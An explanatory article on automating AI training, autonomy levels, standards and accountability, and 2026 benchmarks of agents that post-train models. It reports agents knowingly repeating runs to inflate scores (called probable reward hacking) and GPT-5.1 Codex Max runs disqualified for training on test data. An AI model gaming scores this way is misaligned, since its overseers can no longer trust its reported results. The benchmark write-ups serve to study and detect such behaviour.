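# Automated AI Training, Standards for Autonomous Systems, and Human Accountability

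## The training pipeline, technical standards and degrees of autonomy

Automated AI training is the use of software, including AI systems, to do work on new AI models that researchers and engineers have traditionally done by hand. Computers have always done the arithmetic of training, but developers now also delegate some of the judgement. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It can choose data, start a training run, read the results and decide what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, says that leading AI companies already use their own best models, often before public release, to build better ones.

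An agent of this sort, like a driverless taxi, is an autonomous system because it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Industry bodies write technical standards for such systems, and legislators and courts have to decide who must pay or explain when one causes harm. The main questions are what people can automate, what standards can guarantee, and who is accountable for the result.

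### The training pipeline and its decisions

The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most technical decisions are also financial ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a detailed account of developing a commercial reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the data, code and intermediate versions.

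Developers first collect text, code and other material for the model to learn from, remove duplicates and harmful content, and set the proportions of what remains. Microsoft AI pre-trained its model on 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and used no text generated by language models, on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". Ettinger and colleagues also began with natural data, but they added instructions and worked-out chains of reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Developers can use software to help find good proportions, but not to settle whether a model should imitate other models.

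In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in its data, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave consistently as an assistant. People choose the model's design and size, the amount of data and the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights.

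Nobody can afford to compare many designs at full size, so teams compare them on small models and extrapolate. Microsoft AI trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fits a curve to their results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the error on text that the model has not seen, C is the computation or time used in training, and A, α and E are fitted constants. The team uses the curve to estimate how much computation or time the existing design would need to match a proposed design's error. Dividing that figure by what the proposed design actually used gives its "efficiency gain", and a value above 1 favours the change. The team used this measure on the model's "mixture of experts" layers, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. The existing design had them in every other layer. Two variants with experts in every layer scored 0.94 and 1.03 when the team measured computation,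 and 0.73 and 0.82 when it measured time. The variants were therefore about as efficient as the existing design in computation but clearly less efficient in time, and people had to decide which measure mattered. Microsoft AI also kept an existing scheme for splitting text into tokens because it fitted the company's tools, although the company's own schemes had brought some improvement.

Someone also has to decide when a run ends. Ettinger and colleagues planned the learning rate schedule of their larger model for one full pass through 5.93 trillion tokens, but stopped the run at 5.5 trillion. For the smaller model, they instead stretched the second half of the schedule so that the run would cover the full pass.

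Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or specialist. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs without an example to copy, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs. People decide what earns a high score, and a bad choice can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

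Settings at this stage are chosen largely by trial and error, because theory gives less guidance than it does for pre-training. For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, then spent about 12 hours testing, merging and confirming the versions they would keep. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, before combining them in a single model. The balance between refusing and complying with requests, which Microsoft AI describes as a key difficulty, is a policy decision regardless of the technique used to enforce it.

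Throughout this process, the team has to choose evaluation tests and decide how far to trust them. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, and noise obscures small differences in scores. Ettinger and colleagues grouped their tests with a statistical procedure that used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models, but they set the cut-off and moved a few tests between groups by hand. They also set aside four tests until after release so that no development decision could favour them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is a separate danger because it makes a model look better than it is.

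The last stage is release, when the developer decides whether to publish the model, whether outsiders may download the weights or only use the model through the developer's service, and which filters and tools to put around it. Before release, Microsoft AI had its own staff and independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Training can continue after release. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

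Toner and colleagues divide the daily work between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. An automated pipeline can take over some tasks from either job.

### Degrees of autonomy

*Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The definition applies to one function at a time, as does the model in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying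 it out, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. For choosing and carrying out actions, it uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank developed in the 1970s.

Suppose that a model's test scores have been flat for two days and the team must decide whether to stop the run. The ten levels would look like this:

| Level | What the computer does | The decision to stop a training run |
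|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An engineer reads the logs and decides |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The software lists every saved version at which the run could end |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three versions with the best scores |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends stopping at one version |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | It stops the run once an engineer agrees |
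| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It stops the run in an hour unless an engineer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | It stops the run and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | It stops the run; an engineer who asks can find out why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | It stops the run and reports only what its own rules rate as important |
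| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | It stops or continues the run whatever the engineers want |

Level 6 is the first level at which the software can act without an engineer's approval, because failing to object counts as agreement. It is therefore the first level of an autonomous system in the sense used here. A higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. Engineers have long used simple rules that end a run when the error on unseen data stops falling, which is roughly level 7, and they can predict exactly what such a rule will do. An agent at level 5 that weighs many considerations and presents a persuasive case may be harder to check. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. At level 6, the engineer's job changes from judging the run to noticing errors in the software's assessment.

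A system's level of autonomy on paper can also differ from its level in practice. Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop an automated system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examines the weaknesses of such arrangements in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. If an engineer approves every recommendation, a level 5 system behaves like a level 7 system. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as autonomous wherever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

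Driving has a scale of its own. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know by its number, J3016, sets out six levels according to who does what while a feature is switched on:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
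| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person, who must be ready | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

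For the public, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The column on failure covers the response when automation fails, which the ten-level scale leaves out. In training, an engineer responds by restarting the crashed run. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least a day of their final reinforcement-learning runs to instability.

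J3016 levels describe design intent. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it. Under the taxonomy, a person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the one who must be ready to take over. The EDPS takes nearly the opposite approach and looks at what people actually do. The levels also don't rank quality. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, though a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and users' commands.

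### Technical standards and their legal force

J3016 is a technical standard, a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. It contains only definitions, so a car cannot be "non-compliant" with it. Other standards set requirements or describe how to test whether a product meets them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as those of Britain and Germany. Its technical committees prepare the standards, and any national body interested in a committee's subject has the right to a seat. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology and works closely with ISO. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and SAE International are associations of engineers. More than 9,000 volunteers work on SAE International's standards, formally as individuals rather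 than as representatives of their organisations. Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, which experts can join through their national standards bodies.

SAE International describes the use of J3016 as "entirely voluntary", and most standards start out that way. A standard can gain legal force when a buyer writes it into a contract, a legislature refers to it in a statute, or a court consults it to decide what a careful company would have done. Even a set of definitions can matter, because lawmakers need to specify which vehicles a law covers.

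The European Union has a more formal process, which the European Commission describes in its guidance on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements a standard should cover, and the bodies draft and publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a product that complies with this harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"), and any authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company may show that it complies in another way, but it then loses this presumption.

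The Commission has requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. The work is behind schedule. ISO and IEC already have a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

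### Four senses of responsibility

A system's level of automation does not determine who is responsible for an accident, and SAE International notes that the roles it defines are technical, not legal. The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has at least four meanings. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the harm, which may be a storm or software. Moral responsibility belongs to someone who deserves blame, usually because they knew or should have known the risk and could have acted differently. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty.

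In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a model for deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first. During training, an agent discards the records of patients with a rare heart condition because they look like errors. The company's release manager releases the model despite reading a test report that shows it misses such patients. A hospital then sends home a patient who has a heart attack. The agent's filter caused the harm, and the release manager is to blame for it. The hospital's medical director has to explain the decision to the family and the health inspectorate, and may lose their job over it. If the law makes producers pay for defective products without proof of fault, the company is liable.

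If there were no test report, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the company might still have to pay and the director would still have to explain, but it would be much less clear that anyone deserved blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The hospital might respond by having a nurse sign off on every decision. If the nurse has only a few seconds per patient and no real power to overrule the model, the signature does little more than add a name to the file. The EDPS warns against using people this way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

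## Methods for automating parts of training

Methods for automating training differ in how much they let software decide. In the most limited methods, a program picks numerical settings from ranges that an engineer has chosen. Others let models judge other models' outputs or write their training examples. An agent that rewrites the training code has the most freedom. Every method still leaves people something to decide in advance.

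### Searching over settings and architectures

A training run depends on many hyperparameters, which are settings that the run itself does not learn, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the batch size (the amount of data the model processes between corrections). *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) explains that trying every combination on a grid is impractical for large models because k hyperparameters with m values each require m^k training runs. Fourteen hyperparameters with three values each would require almost 4.8 million runs.

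Random search draws each setting at random from its range, trains a model with that combination, and keeps the best result after a fixed number of runs. It works surprisingly well because often only a few settings matter much, and it tests more values of each than a grid does with the same number of runs. For example, nine random runs test nine learning rates, while a three-by-three grid tests only three.

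Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next run. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) applied it to machine learning, on the argument that when every trial means training a model, some extra computation to choose the trials well is easy to justify. The procedure fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the completed runs. For any untried settings x, this model gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. A formula then rates how worthwhile it would be to try x. The most common choice, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), is expected improvement:

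EI(x) = E[max(0, f* − f(x))]

Here f* is the lowest error so far, f(x) is the unknown error at x, and E is the average over the model's predictions. A result worse than f* counts as zero, because the engineer can simply keep the old settings. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the formula becomes

EI(x) = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f* − μ)/σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. Suppose the lowest error so far is 3.00. Settings A have a predicted error of 2.98 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and settings B have a predicted error of 3.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.020 for A and 0.031 for B, so the procedure tries B. B's predicted error is worse than the current best, but its larger uncertainty gives it a fair chance of turning out much better. The procedure then adds the result to the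 data, refits the model and repeats.

Training results also vary by chance. *Bayesian Optimization with Machine Learning Algorithms Towards Anomaly Detection* (2020) therefore replaces f* in the formula with the lowest error that the statistical model predicts, so that one lucky run does not become the point of comparison.

Successive halving saves computation by ending weak runs early. Despite the name, it often keeps a third of the candidates in each round instead of half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give an example that starts with 81 candidates:

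| Round | Candidates | Units of training for each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | | | 405 |

Training all 81 candidates fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times the total of 405. That total assumes every survivor restarts from scratch in each round. If the engineers save the partly trained models and resume training them, the total falls to 297.

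Successive halving can eliminate a candidate in the first round that learns slowly at first but would have finished best. Li and colleagues' Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving five times, with versions ranging from one that starts 81 candidates on one unit of training each to one that trains five candidates fully. When they tuned a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the version that began with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know beforehand which version to choose. On three other image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, although Bayesian methods were competitive on one of them.

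Neural architecture search applies the same ideas to the design of the network. Engineers define a set of possible designs, often by listing the operations allowed in a small block that the network repeats. The program proposes designs, estimates how good each is, and returns the best. The first systems trained every proposal fully and needed thousands of days of chip time. Later systems shared one set of weights among all candidates, which cut the chip time to roughly that of training one network.

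The contribution of the sophisticated search methods was unclear. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined random search with early stopping and compared it with published results on two standard tests. On the language test, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS, a leading architecture search method. On the image test, its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. A newer method, DARTS, still beat this baseline, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Random search with shared weights then matched the best architecture search results on the language test. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from major conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Random search probably did well because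 people had chosen a set of designs that were mostly good, so even a random choice from it was likely to perform well.

Developers now work out the settings for the largest models on small ones, much as they compare designs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes two current approaches, fitting and transfer. In fitting, engineers find the best settings for a range of small models and extrapolate with a formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, and the best learning rate on both the amount of data and the size of the model. In transfer, engineers tune one small model and rescale its starting weights and learning rates by fixed rules, so that the same settings stay roughly right for the large one. Training can still be unstable under these rules, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer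 and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) traces some unstable runs to too low a learning rate in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers.

Formulas for setting the learning rate still depend on human judgement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a model report from November 2026, describes how engineers ran small experiments on models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters and calculated a learning rate of 0.00051 for a particular batch size. Another developer's published formula gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different training schedule. The engineers warn that their fitted formula depends strongly on the data used to measure the error, which people choose.

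Architecture search is still used, mainly to make models run more efficiently. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (July 2026) described a search that starts from a finished model, scores several possible replacements for a layer, and solves an optimisation problem to pick one per layer within memory and speed limits. Nvidia's engineers searched only the mixture-of-experts layers. They left the attention layers alone because these were already efficient, and trimmed another type of layer evenly because the software for running the model could not handle uneven sizes. For the smaller models in *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), an evolutionary search briefly trained each candidate, discarded the oldest ones as it went, and returned the best-scoring design that met a speed target.

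In all these searches, people decide which settings the program may vary and within what limits, how much computation to use, and which score to judge results by. The program cannot find a design outside the settings and limits they chose.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, but no simple program can tell whether an answer is considerate or a refusal is reasonable. Developers first paid people to compare pairs of answers. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022.

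The developers first write principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime and should not lecture the user. The model in training then produces two answers to the same request. A judge model, which may be a copy of the same model, receives the request, both answers and one or more principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Because judge models tend to favour answers in a particular position, careful developers ask twice, swapping the order of the answers. They can also record how much probability the judge gives to each choice, which distinguishes a clear preference from a near tie.

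A large set of such comparisons can train a reward model, which gives any single answer a number r. The usual formula connects the numbers to preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If both answers have the same reward, the probability that the judge prefers answer A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards as scores. Developers can also take a shorter route, either by training the model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, or by having the judge grade each answer against a checklist during reinforcement learning.

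People still write the principles, choose the requests and the judge, and decide what should happen when two principles conflict. The advantage is that a short document replaces thousands of individual human judgements, and outsiders can read and criticise it. But a judge model can repeat the same mistake in every comparison, whereas human labellers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

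In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model applies written guidelines. They used its verdicts to evaluate papers, not as a training reward. Their automated reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment on different papers.

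Although the averages were similar, the automated reviewer was much more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17%. The human reviewers rejected many more of the papers that deserved acceptance. A developer who trained a model to satisfy the automated reviewer would therefore be rewarding a lot of work that people had rejected.

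### Training data that models write

Models can also write training examples for themselves or other models. In the simplest version, a model attempts each problem in a large set several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The improved model then attempts the problems again. Researchers at Stanford and Google demonstrated this loop for reasoning problems in 2022. Engineers call it distillation when a stronger model writes the examples for a weaker one.

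A model can improve by training on its own output because a filter keeps only the correct solutions. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts, eight independent attempts produce at least one correct solution 83% of the time. The retained examples are all correct, so the model trains on work that is much better than its average.

This arithmetic assumes a perfect checker. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. If 20% of the model's attempts are correct, about 93% of the retained examples will be correct. On harder problems, where only 1% of attempts are correct, the share falls to about 34%. A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless on problems the model can barely solve, where new data would be most valuable. Even an accurate check of the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty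 reasoning.

Agents can now manage the whole cycle. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) gives agents tools and written procedures for post-training small models. The agent first studies the previous version's failures and chooses a source of data. It may extract and clean existing examples, rewrite them, or generate new ones. A validation step then checks the format and removes garbled text, duplicates, unrealistic synthetic examples, and examples that may have leaked from the test. This step can approve the data for training, send it back for repair, or reject the source, in which case the agent must choose another.

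After training, the agent evaluates the model and inspects 15 randomly chosen test examples, along with the correct answers and the model's answers. It decides whether each main weakness comes from the data, the training or the way the test presents its questions, and plans the next round accordingly. Inspecting examples is a sensible way to diagnose errors, but it shows test answers to the agent that writes the training data, so the check for leaks has to work.

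Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the data tools, the agent generated synthetic data 4 times instead of 22, and the share of training commands that failed rose from 7.2% to 12.7% in runs on PostTrainBench, a test of agents that post-train models. The researchers had required the agent to use one particular training program, fine-tune all the weights, and complete a small trial run before a large one. They fixed the training program because of a rule of thumb among human practitioners that stable, comparable results often matter more than the freedom to change the software.

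Developers who train on model-written data must choose the problems, the generating model, the checker and the proportion of natural data to keep. Microsoft AI kept that proportion at 100% in pre-training. Repeated training on poorly filtered model output can make a model worse.

### Agents that edit training code

Agents that edit code can make changes beyond a fixed list of settings. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program for running such an agent. The agent reads the instructions and the training code, proposes a change, runs the training for a fixed time and scores the resulting model on text that was not used in training. It keeps the change if the score improves; otherwise it restores the previous code and tries something else.

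Karpathy let the agent run for two days on a small language model whose training code was only 630 lines long. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. Fewer than 3% of the experiments helped, but failed experiments used few resources and no person had to wait for them.

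Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning (AutoML), a field that includes the searches over settings and architectures described above. Karpathy called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours of chip time and repeated every experiment three times. Each training run lasted five minutes. They scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Karpathy's original settings scored about 0.991.

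| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model proposing settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | The training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | The training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a classical optimiser and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

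TPE and the better agent effectively tied, since they differed by only 0.0002, roughly a tenth of the spread between repetitions of either method. Being able to edit code clearly helped the language models, which did worse than random search when they could only propose settings. TPE's advantage was that it reliably kept track of what had failed. Only 11% of its runs exhausted the chip's memory, compared with 56% for random search, while some of the methods based on smaller language models kept running out of memory even though they had access to all the earlier failures.

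The hybrid combined the strengths of a classical optimiser and a language model. The optimiser kept a running estimate of the best region and proposed settings, and in 30% of the trials the language model received this estimate and could override the proposal. The comparison is limited evidence about agents, because people chose the ranges for the 14 settings, the trained model was tiny, and the agents ran on models from early 2026. But it does show that the critics had a point, since an optimiser that cannot read code may do as well as an agent that can on a small task with well-chosen ranges.

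Autoresearch follows a single line of changes, which can reach a dead end. AIDE, which Weco AI released in 2024, instead keeps every attempt in a tree, where each node is a complete script with a score (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*). Following a fixed rule, AIDE first drafts several different solutions, then repairs broken scripts up to a set number of attempts, and otherwise improves the best working one. Each improvement makes only one change, such as a different optimisation procedure, so that its effect can be measured. The language model receives a short summary of earlier attempts because the full history would eventually exceed the amount of text it can process.

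AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo did better than 51% of human participants on average across 16 Kaggle prediction contests, compared with 35% for a conventional AutoML product given ten minutes per contest. The models have changed since then, but the tree search is still in use. Lu and colleagues' AI Scientist, which also writes papers on its results, searches in four stages: initial investigation, tuning of settings, main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. The best script from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

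AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, maintains a population of programs. A person describes the problem and supplies a working program and an evaluator, code that scores candidate programs. Language models then receive some of the better programs and propose changes. The evaluator runs each new program, and the successful ones join the population, where they can be modified further. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves variety, for instance by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

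Google has used its AlphaEvolve agent on its own training infrastructure. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel (a basic routine that runs on the chip) 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The two figures imply that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is still valuable because training runs are so expensive, and the optimisation took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which schedules jobs in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

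A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gave no new figure for Gemini.

People using these agents no longer list the possible changes, but they still decide which files the agent may edit, how long each experiment may last, when the search should stop and what the score measures. Writing down the goal can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals, because they did not think to state some constraints until the system produced solutions that violated them.

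### Scores that are cheap and trustworthy

All these methods make hundreds or thousands of attempts, so they need an automatic score that takes little compute to produce. Karpathy argues that agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a substitute that takes less compute, such as the performance of a smaller network. Chip kernels suit these methods especially well because, as *Kernel-Smith* (2026) notes, a computer can measure both their correctness and their speed.

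Yet even speed is easy to mismeasure. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) lists several ways in which reported kernel improvements have proved false. A graphics chip works independently of the program that sends it instructions, so a badly placed timer may stop before the chip has finished. A kernel may pass a narrow set of tests by returning its input unchanged, or the original it is compared with may be unnecessarily slow. The researchers therefore tested correctness on random inputs, measured the original's speed once under controlled conditions, and used that figure for every comparison.

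Another problem is that the more changes an agent tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance. Suppose repeated runs of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, about as much as TPE's results did in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. If an agent makes ten changes that have no effect, the best of the ten runs will on average score about 0.003 better than the original, which is 15 times the gap between TPE and the Opus agent. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore keep some useless changes unless it repeats the promising runs or checks them on data not used in the search.

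An agent can also exploit this effect knowingly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a post-training technique, and two of the agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. This is probably reward hacking, and the researchers had to check the work by hand to find it. Karpathy guarded against lucky scores by testing the 20 improvements on a larger model, where luck on the small one would not have helped.

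## Controlled tests of agents that train models

A score that an agent reports for its own experiments may depend heavily on luck. In a controlled test, researchers give different agents the same task, tools and budget, and measure the results themselves. The 2026 tests range from ten-hour exercises that are scored automatically to six-day research projects that experts grade by hand. Agents do well when an established technique will raise the score, and badly when they have to find a new technique or recognise that their plan has failed.

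### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could post-train a model without help. An agent receives a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to improve it on, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code, data or suggested method. It is not allowed to train on the benchmark's own questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. Another language model checks the agent's code for violations, and a disqualified run receives the base model's score.

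A full evaluation takes 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python programs (HumanEval), creative writing, medical advice and function calling (BFCL), in which the model has to turn a request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

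In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python. The base model got none of the first 20 problems right. The agent found a public set of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of its steps complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and found a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. In total, the run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model.

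Some benchmarks leave much more room for improvement than others, so Rank and colleagues weight them. The weight of benchmark i is

w_i = 1 / (s_i^official − s_i^base)

Here s_i^official is the average score of the official post-trained versions of the four models, and s_i^base is the average score of the base models. Dividing each weight by the sum of all seven makes the weights add up to 1. Raising the models from base to official level on any one benchmark adds about 6.2 points to the overall score, although this takes a gain of 83.5 percentage points in function calling and only 27.5 in competition mathematics. The unmodified base models score 7.5% overall, and the official versions score 51.1%.

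The first version of *PostTrainBench* reported a top score of 23.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The later version, for the major machine learning conference ICML, reports 27.9% for the best agent. Both scores are far below those of the official models and not far above the 18.1% that the base models reach without further training when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

The models that Opus 4.6 trained beat prompted base models by 5.1 points on the weighted score, and function calling accounts for more than all of that lead. Base models produced a correct call only 1.7% of the time, even when given examples, while the trained models averaged 75.9%. That difference is worth about 5.5 points. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models scored slightly worse after ten hours of training than well-prompted base models. The comparison slightly disadvantages the trained models, because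 they had to answer most benchmarks without examples.

On function calling, some agents trained models to higher scores than the makers' official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official one. But Google's engineers had to produce a model that could converse, reason and write code in many languages, whereas the agent could give up those abilities to raise one score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was also erratic, averaging 30.8% on function calling, partly because the judge disqualified some of its runs for training on the test.

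Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within roughly six months. Rank and colleagues expect progress to about 30% to be relatively easy, because an agent can get there by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. Going from there to 50% probably requires distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or a new method. The agents seldom tried any of these. All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. A separate benchmark, Agent² RL-Bench, focuses on whether agents can set up reinforcement learning.

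The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it working on a task, also affects the result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. This difference is a good reason for Epoch AI, a research institute that charts the benchmark's public leaderboard, to show the scaffold next to each score.

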